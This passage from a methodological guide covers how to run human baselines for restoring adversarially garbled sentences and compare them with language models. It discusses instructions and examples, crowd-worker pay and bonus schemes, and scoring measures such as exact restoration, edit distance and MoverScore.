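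People also bring a lifetime of reading to the task. A language model has been trained on even more text, but may not identify what the researcher wants from it. Webson and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Andrew Lampinen on comparing models with people, in which he argues that tests without examples may underestimate what models can do. A model has learned to continue many kinds of text, so it might follow a test question with a blank line for someone to fill in, or with a joke about the question. A paid participant who has just read the instructions is unlikely to do either. Examples therefore help a model identify the task as well as perform it.

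This argument is weaker for models trained to follow instructions. Webson and colleagues used only such models, partly for this reason, but they still agree with Lampinen that tests with examples are probably a better measure of what a model can do. They also point out that people get practice trials in most cognitive science experiments. The drawback of using examples is that they affect the result, sometimes in unexpected ways.

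### Learning during the task

Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot that shows how people learn as they go. Students answered 32 questions in a row under a single instruction. One group learned after each answer whether it was correct, and the other got no feedback. An answer counted as correct if it was right about whether the second text followed from the first, even when the instruction described a different task.

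A student told to judge whether one text paraphrased the other soon worked out the real task with feedback. Without feedback, the same instruction misled a student throughout. When students were told to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, one with feedback worked out the real task, but another never settled on an interpretation. Students without feedback noticed that almost every sentence was grammatical and began to doubt that judging grammar was the real task. One decided that "grammar" might also cover whether the statement was true.

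Only eight students in the pilot received feedback, and they were spread over several instructions, so the pilot can't show how common each response is. But it does show that people may change their understanding of a task just by seeing more items. In a restoration test, someone who sees several full shuffles may realise that letters can be in any order, even if no example showed this and nobody confirms the answers.

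Learning of this kind makes the average hard to interpret. If readers restore 50% of sentences at the start of a session and improve steadily to 70% by the end, their average is 60%. A shorter test would give a lower score for the same people and attacks. Fatigue could have the opposite effect or hide the learning altogether.

### OrderProbe: people and models under different prompts

The OrderProbe benchmark shows how much a comparison between models and people can depend on the model's prompt. It contains 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For example, 画蛇添足 ("draw a snake and add feet") means to spoil something by doing too much. Four characters can be arranged in 24 orders, and OrderProbe uses the 23 wrong ones. The researchers removed expressions that could be rearranged into another established expression, so each item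 has only one correct answer.

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, native or highly proficient speakers restored a sample of these expressions without dictionaries or searches. The sample had 120 expressions in each Chinese script and 100 each in Japanese and Korean, with three scrambled versions of each expression. Twelve models attempted the full benchmark.

| Script | People | People's average time | Twelve-model average, no examples | Best model, no examples |
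|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 88.6% | 7.4 seconds | 25.2% | 37.6% |
| Traditional Chinese | 84.1% | 8.1 seconds | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Japanese | 72.8% | 10.6 seconds | 19.7% | 30.4% |
| Korean | 46.5% | 14.9 seconds | 5.7% | 11.6% |

People did far better than the models in every script. Both did worst in Korean, where each character stands for a syllable and usually reveals less about the meaning than a Chinese character does.

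The gap narrows under other prompts. The researchers also tested the models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and with one that contained three solved examples. The simple average of the four human scores is 73.0%, which gives these rough gaps:

| Prompt | Twelve-model average | Gap to people | Best model | Gap to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 21.0% | 52 points | 31.1% | 42 points |
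| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 31.2% | 42 points | 62.2% | 11 points |
| Three examples with reasoning | 36.8% | 36 points | 61.2% | 12 points |

The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, because Korean makes up a quarter of the human average but appears to make up less of the full benchmark, so people would score higher on the full mix. Even so, one reader could conclude that people are far ahead of every model, and another that the best model is within about ten points. Individual models changed even more than the average. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20.1% with no examples, 49.1% with three examples and 62.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

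Some of this difference may come from the instructions the models received. The participants knew they had to recover the expression, and could also explain its meaning. According to the paper's main text, the models had to give both the expression and its meaning. But the printed prompt for the condition without examples contains only a request for the meaning, with no mention that the characters are in the wrong order. If the models received that prompt, their 21% is a poor measure of how well they can unscramble an expression.

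The reasoning prompt includes an instruction to check whether the characters are out of order. It contains no solved examples, yet it accounts for about 10 of the 16 points between the lowest and highest averages. Part of that gain may come from the reasoning itself and part from the information about the task, which the participants had from the start.

Requiring an explanation of the meaning may also have lowered the models' scores. When the researchers asked only for the restored expression in a separate prompt, the models got 43.5% right on a sample of 200 inputs. They scored 21.0% on the full benchmark, but the comparison is only suggestive because the inputs differed. But in another test, success on common expressions fell from 61% to 20% when the researchers removed hints about meaning and asked only for the expression. The two tests changed different things, so they don't show whether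 asking for an explanation helps or hurts.

All three examples also swapped the first half of the expression with the second, as in 添足画蛇 for 画蛇添足, a pattern that a model could copy. This is only one of the 23 wrong orders, so a model that swapped the halves back every time would be right on about 4% of the inputs. The models scored far higher, so they must have learned something more general, either from the examples or before seeing them. Examples with three different orders would still have been a better guide to the task.

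OrderProbe does not state how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, how much they were paid, or whether they saw any examples. Without knowing whether they saw examples, we can't tell which prompt gave the models the most similar preparation. The models are also out of date, since the researchers ran them between October 2025 and January 2026. OrderProbe is therefore better evidence that prompts affect comparisons between people and models than that people still outperform models.

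### Practice with feedback

Some researchers give people much more preparation than three examples. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put crowd workers through a practice phase before estimating human performance on several tasks in *SuperGLUE*, a set of language-understanding tests. Workers read the instructions, could consult a page of common questions, and answered up to 30 practice items. After each answer, they clicked a "Check Work" button to see the correct one.

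The practice round also served as screening, since only workers who completed at least five items and scored at or above the median could go on to the main test. There they saw the same instructions without the answers. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The human score therefore comes from a majority vote among trained and selected people, and is likely to be higher than one ordinary person's score.

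This much preparation can still be fair. The programs in that comparison had learned from hundreds or thousands of solved examples, including 9,427 for a test of yes-or-no questions, so 30 for a person was not excessive. Even with practice, some human scores were low. On a task that asked whether two sentences with similar wording meant the same thing, people scored 84% and BERT scored 91.9%. Wang and colleagues left that task out of the benchmark. They called their human estimates conservative because the scores depended on clear instructions and on the workers' ability and effort.

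For restoration, the kind of practice people get should depend on the defence. If the defence contains rules for particular attacks, people should practise on those attacks and see the answers afterwards. If it is attack-agnostic, they can practise on attacks that do not appear in the test. This teaches them how to enter their answers and how much care the task needs, without preparing them for the alterations they will face.

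### A procedure for a restoration test

1. **Pilot the instructions.** Give a few people a short version of the test, including unaltered sentences and some with ambiguous words. Ask them afterwards how they decided what to write and what they thought of the instructions, as Webson and colleagues did. If two people give different answers because they understood the task differently, rewrite the instructions. Don't include these people in the final baseline.
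2. **Balance the examples across attacks.** With 27 readers and three examples each, there are 81 places to fill, so each of nine attacks can appear nine times. For each attack, the researcher can then compare the nine readers who saw an example with the 18 who did not. If each reader restores about six sentences per attack, that is roughly 54 restorations against 108, enough to reveal a large effect. Examples should never reuse a test sentence.
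3. **Randomise the order for each reader.** Otherwise learning and fatigue will affect some attacks more than others. If every reader met the full shuffles last, for instance, a low score could mean that shuffles are hard or that everyone was tired.
4. **Test for learning.** Compare the first 20 sentences with the last 20. With 27 readers this gives 540 restorations in each group, so a change of about six percentage points would probably not be due to chance, if the restorations were independent. (Those from the same reader are not fully independent, so the analysis should compare each reader's early and late scores.) A growing number of copying errors on unaltered sentences is a sign of fatigue.
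5. **Give the model the same text.** Use the same instructions and examples for both, and publish any change, however small. Test the model with and without the examples, since one condition alone may give a misleading gap. To match what people can learn during the session, also run a version in which the model sees the earlier test sentences and its own answers, with feedback only if people got it. A program such as BERT-Defense can't read instructions, so the researcher should instead list the rules it contains and show which of them the human readers also knew.

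## Setting the pay and the bonus

Readers who understand the instructions may still rush if being careful earns them almost nothing extra. The researcher must decide how much to pay everyone who finishes and whether to add a bonus for good restorations.

### Working out the base pay

The usual method is to choose an hourly rate, time a few readers on the whole test, and multiply the rate by the time they take. Keller and colleagues paid workers an average of $3.56 for 43.9 minutes, or about $4.87 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Paying the minimum wage would have cost $5.30 per worker, or about $47 more in total for all 27 workers, before platform fees.

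Pay based on the average time still underpays slow readers. The standard deviation was 20.1 minutes, so a worker one standard deviation slower than average needed 64 minutes and would have earned $4.97 an hour at a base of $5.30. If the times followed a bell curve, four in five workers finished within about 61 minutes, and a base of $7.37 would have paid them at least $7.25 an hour.

Pilots are also small, and with ten readers and times as varied as these, the pilot average could easily be 12 minutes too low. A researcher who measured 32 minutes and paid $3.87 would think she was paying $7.25 an hour, but readers who took 44 minutes would get $5.28 an hour. She can correct this by timing the real test and topping up the pay afterwards. The timing should include the instructions, the worked examples and any questionnaire.

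### What crowd workers earn

Pay of $4.87 an hour was not unusual for Mechanical Turk. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plugin to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. Requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average, but the median requester paid $4.57, and those who paid least posted much of the work. The median wage for transcribing text from images, one of the tasks closest to restoration, was $1.13 an hour.

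Unpaid time explains part of the gap between what requesters paid and what workers earned. Tasks that workers started and then returned took up 32% of the recorded hours and paid nothing. Some of these tasks were probably left open in a browser tab, since the average returned task lasted six minutes but the median was 28 seconds. Among tasks with a known outcome, rejected work took up under 1% of the time. The unpaid time on returned tasks is a reason to pay people who leave a 44-minute reading test early for the part they completed.

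Minimum-wage laws often don't apply to crowd workers, because platforms treat them as contractors. Some researchers pay the minimum anyway. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of pay in studies of people making decisions with AI, quotes one study that paid the equivalent of the federal minimum and another that paid what its platform considered "good". *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* treats fair compensation as a question of research ethics, regardless of what the law requires. Wage laws, platform minimums and university ethics rules all change, so the researcher should check the current ones, including those where the readers live, before recruiting.

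### Pay in published human baselines

Low pay may also make a human baseline too low. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores behind SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two well-known benchmarks on which programs had outscored people. The table lists the pay they found and the best program's lead over people at the time. A minus sign means people were ahead.

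| Baseline | What people did | Hourly pay | Program's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Answered questions needing common sense | $3.60 | 4.7 |
| SQuAD1.1 | Marked the answer in a paragraph | $9.00 | 8.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 | The same, with some unanswerable questions | $10.50 | 4.1 |
| RTE | Judged whether one text implies another | $17.00 ($7.60 in training) | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | Answered yes-or-no questions | $23.75 | 3.4 |
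| CommitmentBank | Judged what a speaker believes | $23.75 | 2.8 |
| Winogender | Worked out whom a pronoun refers to | $23.75 | 0.7 |
| COPA | Chose the likelier cause or effect | $23.75 | −0.6 |
| Winograd | Worked out what a pronoun refers to | $23.75 | −1.4 |
| Broad diagnostic | Judged whether one text implies another | $23.75 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | Answered questions about several sentences | Not declared | 7.8 |
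| WiC | Judged whether a word has the same meaning twice | Not given | −2.3 |

Programs had a larger lead over people on each of the three baselines where people earned less than $11 than on any of the seven where they earned $17 or more. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 rate may partly explain the large gap on ReCoRD, and that low pay might also explain why people got 18.2% of MultiRC wrong, though the rate for that baseline is unknown.

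However, the better-paid baselines also differed in other ways. All seven trained and screened their workers and took a majority vote of five answers. SQuAD1.1 scored one person's answer against those of others, which by itself probably lowers the human score. The six baselines that paid $23.75 range from a program lead of 3.4 points to a human lead of 3.7, so the task matters too. To isolate the effect of pay, a study would have to randomly assign workers different rates for the same task.

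Even the published rates are not fully comparable. SQuAD1.1 advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. If the $9 hourly rate was based on that pace, each question paid six cents, and a worker who spent a minute on each would have earned $3.60 an hour.

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend paying people more, training them properly and publishing their hourly rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, goes further, stating that incentives can have "a substantial impact" on human scores. It cites Tedeschi and colleagues as part of its support, but their comparison can't establish that effect, and randomised experiments are better evidence for it.

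### Experiments on pay and quality

In early experiments, people who were offered more money did more work, but no more accurately. Mason and Watts found this in 2009 when they paid people to put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order. The Pennsylvania Gazette, reporting a lecture by Watts, describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes it as a fixed payment per task. If the payment was fixed, the result is unsurprising, because a worker earns more by starting the next task than by checking the last one.

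Yin and colleagues tested bonuses that did depend on performance. Workers on Mechanical Turk did two tasks in a row, either clicking a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for success. Each group had 100 workers. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size made no significant difference to quality or effort.

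But changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.76 fewer differences in the second pair of pictures than the trend among workers who stayed at 32 cents would predict. They seemed to judge the second bonus against the first. A restoration test should therefore offer the same bonus throughout, or readers may try less hard on sentences with a smaller bonus.

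Every group in that experiment could earn a bonus of at least four times the base pay, so it can't show whether a bonus is better than none. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) included groups without a bonus in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They inserted 20 typos into an article of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to find them. Some workers were offered another $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't.

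Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues think these workers were trying to avoid rejection, and another result supports this. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a performance bonus found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer. With a performance bonus, the promise made no significant difference. A researcher can therefore guarantee the base pay, which is fairer, and rely on the performance bonus to encourage effort. The performance bonus was also cheaper than the unconditional one, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

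In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus had no effect, but larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. This may explain why other studies found no effect. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, compared 14 ways of motivating workers, but its performance bonuses were only three cents on top of base pay of 30 cents. Very small bonuses may even worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly when offered a tiny payment per answer than when offered no such payment.

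### When effort improves the score

Bonuses also failed to improve accuracy on two of Ho and colleagues' four tasks, both transcription. For handwriting, 220 workers copied text from two images, and some could earn $1 for getting 90% of the words right. Workers without the bonus already averaged 95.2%, so there was little room to improve. For speech, 400 workers transcribed short clips of people with heavy accents. They averaged only 75.4% without a bonus, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% still made no significant difference, apparently because trying harder doesn't help much when a listener can't make out a word.

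Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only if extra effort improves the work. They suggest running a pilot at fixed pay and plotting each worker's time against quality. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but there was no significant relationship in the two transcription tasks. The plot can mislead because slow workers may be more careful in general, but it requires almost nothing extra if the researcher is already timing a pilot.

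For restoration, she should make a separate plot for each attack. People may solve a full shuffle if they spend more time on it, but they may gain little by staring at a distorted letter they don't recognise. If so, a bonus would raise the human score on shuffles more than on visual attacks, and so change which attacks seem hardest for people.

### What the 2021 bonus was worth

Keller and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $1 for about 60 sentences, an average of at most 1.7 cents per sentence. A worker who spent 30 more seconds on a hard sentence would have earned $2 an hour for the extra time if the effort was certain to succeed, and $1 an hour if it had an even chance. Even with certain success, the bonus would have to be about six cents per sentence, or $3.63 in total, for the extra time to earn $7.25 an hour. By comparison, Ho and colleagues offered $1 for tasks that took about nine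 minutes.

The workers' bonuses averaged $0.56, with a standard deviation of $0.40. Luck can't explain such a wide spread if the bonus was proportional to the number of sentences restored. If every worker had a 56% chance on every sentence, the standard deviation over 60 sentences would be only about six cents. There are several other possible explanations:

- **The readers differed greatly.** Some may have restored nearly everything and others almost nothing.
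- **Some readers didn't try.** With so little at stake, they may have typed anything to collect the $3.
- **The formula exaggerated small differences.** For example, it might have paid nothing below 50% correct and the full dollar above 70%.
- **The bonus was mostly all or nothing.** If 56% of workers had received $1 and the rest nothing, the standard deviation would be $0.50.

The formula and each worker's score would show whether the last two apply. To distinguish inability from lack of effort, a researcher would also need the time spent on each sentence and the errors on unaltered sentences. A worker who copies unaltered sentences perfectly and spends a minute on each shuffled one, but still fails, is probably trying, while one who makes mistakes everywhere and finishes in 15 minutes probably isn't. If many of the 27 workers were like the second, the human baseline was too low.

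### Bonus rules and how readers can exploit them

Performance bonuses are the most common incentive in the studies that *Incentive-Tuning* reviews, and accuracy is the most common measure. Restoration offers several ways to measure accuracy, and they reward different behaviour. Suppose an attack replaces three characters in a 40-character sentence. Three possible rules would pay these shares of the sentence's bonus:

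| What the reader does | Exact sentence | Share of characters correct | Share of damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the altered text | 0% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Corrects two of the three characters | 0% | 97.5% | 67% |
| Restores the sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Paying by the character is the worst of these because someone who just copies the text gets almost the full bonus. If all 60 sentences were like this one and the maximum bonus was $1, perfect work would earn only 7.5 cents more than copying.

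Paying for damage repaired removes that loophole. The researcher measures the edit distance between the altered text and the original, then pays according to the share of it that the reader eliminates, with a minimum of zero. Unaltered sentences have no damage to repair, so they need their own rule, such as full payment for an exact copy. This method can still discourage guessing, which conflicts with an instruction to guess. If the original word is "house" and a reader who sees "hous" wrongly guesses "hours", the distance rises from one edit to two.

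Paying only for sentences that readers get exactly right always makes a guess worthwhile, but it gives nothing for a near miss. It also rewards readers for hurrying past hard sentences. At six cents per correct sentence, a reader who spends 15 seconds on each lightly misspelled sentence and gets 95% of them right earns $13.68 an hour, while one who spends two minutes on each fully shuffled sentence and gets 40% right earns $0.72. Paying more for shuffled sentences would even this out, but readers would then know which sentences to take seriously.

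A threshold bonus, such as $3 for restoring at least 42 of 60 sentences, motivates mainly those who expect to finish near the threshold. Strong readers can stop trying once they are sure of the bonus, and weak ones may give up at the start. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, a bonus for finding every typo that others found worked no better than no bonus. Workers told to find at least five typos found 1.9 fewer than those told to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 typos is also five. A low target that people can count towards seems to encourage them to stop when they reach it, so the researcher should not show a running score.

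In a tournament, she might pay $3 to the top nine of 27 readers. Readers who expect to lose would then have no reason to try, and luck can decide the ranking, since the scores of two equally good readers can easily differ by several sentences out of 60. If the top third wins, someone can also exploit the rule by submitting rubbish from extra accounts. Every three such accounts add one more prize, which makes it easier for that person's genuine entry to win.

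Some schemes pay workers for matching each other's answers. In the comparison of 14 schemes, a penalty for disagreeing with other workers was one of the two most effective, raising the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer (Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work*, 2011). Such schemes are useful when the researcher has no answer key, but in restoration she has one, and a penalty for disagreement would punish a reader who was the only one to solve a difficult sentence.

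When exact restoration is the main measure, a fixed amount per exactly restored sentence is probably the best of these rules. It is easy for readers to understand, it rewards guessing, and the researcher can make the amount large enough to matter. If she mainly reports edit distance, paying for damage repaired is a better match.

### Outside help and who stays

A bonus for correct answers also rewards people for looking them up. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions alone and with an AI chatbot, ran one pilot that paid for correct answers and one that didn't. Average accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the incentive in 19 of 27 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20, so this is weak evidence of a small improvement.

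The researchers saw no sign of cheating. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone corrected a wrong answer after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. This suggests that people were using the chatbot provided and not some other tool. It is little evidence about the questions they answered alone, where outside help would have raised the score from the start. Restoration readers always work alone, so the result is little evidence that they wouldn't cheat.

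Flat pay also rewards workers for using outside help. A worker in the 2021 test who pasted each sentence into a modern chatbot might need ten seconds per sentence and would finish in ten minutes. The $3 base alone would come to $18 an hour, compared with $4.10 for someone who took the average time. The $1 bonus for a perfect score would raise this to $24. Removing the bonus would leave most of the incentive to cheat while giving honest readers less reason to try. Supervising the readers addresses the problem more directly.

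Pay can also change the baseline by changing who stays. Weak readers earn less from a bonus, so more of them may leave. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people finished under different pay schemes, but their tasks were short, and the result may differ for a 44-minute test. To keep the groups comparable in one experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited workers through a five-cent task, randomly assigned them to pay schemes, and only then told them what the main task paid. A researcher can do the same and count how many in each group start and finish.

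She can then measure how the bonus affects the baseline. If readers restore 60% of sentences exactly, a base of $5.30 plus six cents per exact sentence gives an average payment of $7.46. A second group could receive $7.46 regardless of score. With 27 readers in each group and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between readers, a difference of about 11 points would be statistically significant. Each group would cost about $201 before fees, roughly twice what Keller and colleagues paid their workers.

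## Scoring the restorations

A careful reader might restore "A man ix riding ;n s voat." as "a man is riding in a boat." The original had "on", so the answer is wrong by one letter. Under one common measure it is a complete failure, and under another it is 96% correct. The human baseline therefore depends on the measure, as well as on how the researcher treats typing slips and combines several readers' answers.

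### Measuring one restored sentence

The strictest of the three measures that Keller and colleagues used is the exact restoration rate. If *x*ᵢ is the original of sentence *i*, *r*ᵢ is the restoration and *n* is the number of sentences, the rate is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [r_i = x_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two strings match (ignoring letter case) and 0 if they don't. The boat sentence contributes 0.

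Its edit distance, *d*(*r*, *x*), is 1, because changing one letter gives the original. Long sentences offer more chances for mistakes, which is why Eger and colleagues normalised the distance by length:

$$e = \frac{d(r, x)}{\max(|r|, |x|)}$$

The boat sentence has 26 characters including spaces and the full stop, so *e* is 1/26, or 3.8%. Averaging *e* over sentences gives short sentences as much weight as long ones. If a reader makes two errors in a 10-character sentence and none in a 90-character sentence, the average is 10%, although only 2% of the characters are wrong. Researchers should say which figure they report.

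If *y* is the altered text, the share of the damage repaired, which Cao and colleagues call the recovery rate, is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d(r_i, x_i)}{\sum_i d(y_i, x_i)}$$

The paper's printed formula has the subtraction the wrong way round, but its results fit this version. The attack on the boat sentence made four edits and the reader left one uncorrected, so *R* is 75%. Several language models in the experiment scored below zero because they made the text worse. Errors lower *R* more when the attack is light. Two stray edits lower it by 50 percentage points if the attack made four edits, but by only five points if it made 40. This may be why GPT-4 stayed above 95% in most conditions but not when only a fifth of the words were scrambled.

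Keller and colleagues' third measure, MoverScore, compares meanings. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, represented each word as a list of numbers computed by BERT, so that words with similar meanings in context have similar numbers. They then calculated the least effort needed to turn one sentence's words into the other's:

$$D = \min_{F} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}$$

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the distance between word *i* of one sentence and word *j* of the other, and *F*ᵢⱼ is how much of word *i*'s weight moves to word *j*. All the weight has to move, and rarer words can have more weight. A smaller *D* means a higher MoverScore.

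In a simplified example, the seven words of the boat sentence have equal weight and the unchanged words match perfectly. If the distance between "in" and "on" is 0.35 (an invented figure), *D* is 0.35/7 = 0.05. If another reader wrote "a man is riding on a goat" and "goat" is 0.70 from "boat", *D* would be 0.10. Both readers made one edit, but the second changed the meaning more.

### When the measures disagree

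The measures can also rank two programs differently. Under the strongest double attack in the 2021 paper, the attack-agnostic version of BERT-Defense scored worse than the spellchecker on edit distance (22.3 against 20.5) but better on MoverScore (0.257 against 0.12).

A wrong but fluent guess can be further from the original than the attacked text was, as in the sentence about Chinese audit records. The attack turned "audit records" into "tufai rsxrdeo", which is nine edits from the original. The word recogniser left both words unchanged, so the distance stayed at nine. BERT-Defense produced "turn us over", which is ten edits away.

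MoverScore is still not enough on its own. Zhao and colleagues tested it against human ratings of machine translations and found an average correlation of 0.743, compared with 0.610 for an older measure, METEOR++. But on computer-generated replies about hotels and restaurants, no measure they tried had even a moderate correlation with human ratings. They suspected that BERT represents names and numbers poorly, and news headlines are full of both. If a reader restores "10 militants" as "16 militants", the mistake is serious but may barely lower the MoverScore.

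BERT-based measures also depend heavily on how many words two sentences share, according to *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021). The goat sentence shares six of its seven words with the original, so it may score well. Since BERT-Defense picks words to which BERT assigns high probability, BERT-based scores may favour it over people.

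A meaning-based score treats "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today" as close, to use an example from *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026). A moderator checking whether a post is a threat might accept such a paraphrase, but a reader asked for the original sentence has not recovered it by giving a paraphrase. The exact restoration rate is therefore the natural main measure for a claim about restoration, with normalised edit distance to show how bad the failures are. Anyone who adds MoverScore should publish its settings, because *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the scores change with choices such as whether to remove punctuation and how to weight rare words.

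### Errors that come from typing

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the attack. In the VIPER experiment, readers copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences exactly, while a program that returns its input unchanged would score 100%. Most of the errors were misspellings or the wrong kind of quotation mark. Readers exactly restored slightly more of the sentences with easy alterations, 75%, but got a slightly higher share of the characters wrong. Eger and colleagues thought this higher character error rate might be due to chance, because more of those sentences contained quotation marks.

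A low rate of typing errors can affect a large share of sentences. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they typed sentences without being able to correct mistakes. They made errors on 3.9% of keystrokes, but 65% of the sentences contained at least one. Correction helps but doesn't remove every error. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied sentences on their phones, and the text they submitted still had an error rate of 2.3%.

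A clean-text control measures these slips, but only if the unaltered sentences are as hard to type as the altered ones. *The Typability Index* (Williams, Warburton and colleagues, 2026) uses typing records from more than 168,000 people to predict how fast people can copy a sentence. Useful predictors include the share of lowercase letters, word frequency and syllable count. The index predicts speed, not accuracy, but headlines full of names and numbers are still unlikely to be a good control for simple captions. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same sentences in both conditions and giving each reader only one version of each.

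### Correcting the human score

A sentence counts as restored only if the person both reads it and types it correctly. If typing slips and reading failures are independent, the researcher can estimate the share of altered sentences people read correctly by dividing the exact restoration rate on altered text by the rate on clean text. If people restore 60% of altered sentences and copy 80% of clean ones exactly, the estimated reading rate is 0.60/0.80 = 75%.

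Perception researchers use a similar correction for lapses of attention. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes how lapses compress the whole accuracy curve, because they lower scores even on the easiest trials. When people choose between two options, they still guess right on half of their lapses, so a lapse rate of 20% limits accuracy to 90%. A sentence spoiled by a typing slip can't be right by chance, so if slips spoil 20% of sentences, at most 80% can be restored exactly.

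The independence assumption can fail, for example because readers who type carelessly may also read carelessly. Suppose half the readers copy 95% of clean sentences correctly and can read 90% of altered ones, while the other half copy 65% correctly and can read 50%. The group then restores 59% of altered sentences and copies 80% of clean ones correctly, so the correction gives 74%, although the true average is 70%. Correcting each reader's score separately avoids this error, but requires more than the six or so unaltered sentences that each worker saw in the BERT-Defense test. With six, one mistake lowers the clean score from 100% to 83%.

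Difficult text can also change how people type. A reader who has just solved an anagram may forget the next word, or may check her answer more carefully than when she is copying. Some errors on clean text have causes other than typing slips. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* makes this point about perception experiments, where people can get the easiest item wrong because they failed to perceive it. In a restoration test, someone who expects damage might change "airstrikes" to "air strikes". The researcher should therefore read the errors on clean text before dividing by *C*.

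If she doubts the independence assumption but thinks slips are equally common on both kinds of text, she can still give a range. In the example, slips spoil 20% of the altered sentences. The reading rate is 60% if all the slips fall on sentences that people had misread, and 80% if they all fall on sentences that people had read correctly.

A program's score does not need the same correction, because when BERT-Defense changes a clean sentence, it makes a mistake that a user would want to know about. In Keller and colleagues' test, it made more of these mistakes than the spellchecker but fewer than the word recogniser. The researcher should publish the human score both with and without the correction, because the corrected score is only an estimate of how well people read.

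### Tolerant matching and a second look

Another option is to ignore obvious slips. The scoring program can treat straight and curly quotation marks as the same and ignore extra spaces. It could also accept an answer with one wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped, when the result isn't a word, so that "regualtors" counts as "regulators" but "battles" doesn't count as "battle". The researcher should set these rules before seeing the answers and apply them to the machine's answers too. The rules will sometimes hide a real reading failure, as when someone copies a garbled word without understanding it.

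She can also show readers their answers again and ask them to fix any typing errors. Speech transcription offers some evidence on how much checking helps. For Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, three professionals transcribed the same telephone calls and a fourth checked their work:

| Transcriber | Words wrong, before checking | Words wrong, after checking |
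|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% |

Checking removed between 4% and 9% of the errors. Taking care from the start matters more. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription of the same kind of speech.

If a second person checks a reader's restorations, the human score measures the performance of two people. Having the reader check her own work avoids this, but she may use the extra time to solve a word she had given up on. Saving her answers from before and after the check lets the researcher see whether she fixed a slip or changed her reading.

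### Combining several readers

When several people restore the same sentence, the researcher has to turn their answers into one figure. Suppose four readers restore five sentences, and that "wrong (a)" and "wrong (b)" are different wrong answers:

| Sentence | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong (a) | Right | Right |
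| 3 | Right | Wrong (a) | Wrong (b) | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong (a) | Right | Wrong (a) | Wrong (b) | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Wrong (a) | Wrong (a) | Wrong (b) | Wrong |

The readers gave 11 right answers out of 20, a mean of 55%. Scoring only the most common answer to each sentence gives 60%, and requiring at least three readers to agree on it gives 40%. The best individual scored 80%. If a sentence counts as restored whenever any reader got it right, the score is 100%. A program that restored 70% of these sentences would beat people under the first three rules and lose under the last two.

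The mean score describes a typical reader, and Keller and colleagues used it for their four restorations of each sentence. The best individual's score is partly luck unless the researcher chose that person based on their scores on other sentences. The 100% isn't any reader's score, because choosing whose answer to use would require the answer key.

Voting works badly on whole sentences because people rarely make identical mistakes. Suppose three readers write "a man is riding in a boat", "a man is ridng on a boat" and "a man is riding on a goat". All three are wrong and no two agree, but a vote on each word gives the correct sentence, "a man is riding on a boat". The researcher could instead choose the answer with the smallest average distance to the others. *Clinical Annotations for Automatic Stuttering Severity Assessment* (2025) compares this method with others for combining annotators'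 work. It can only choose an answer that someone gave, so it wouldn't help with these three readers. If a fourth reader got the sentence right, it would choose that answer, which is one edit from each of the others.

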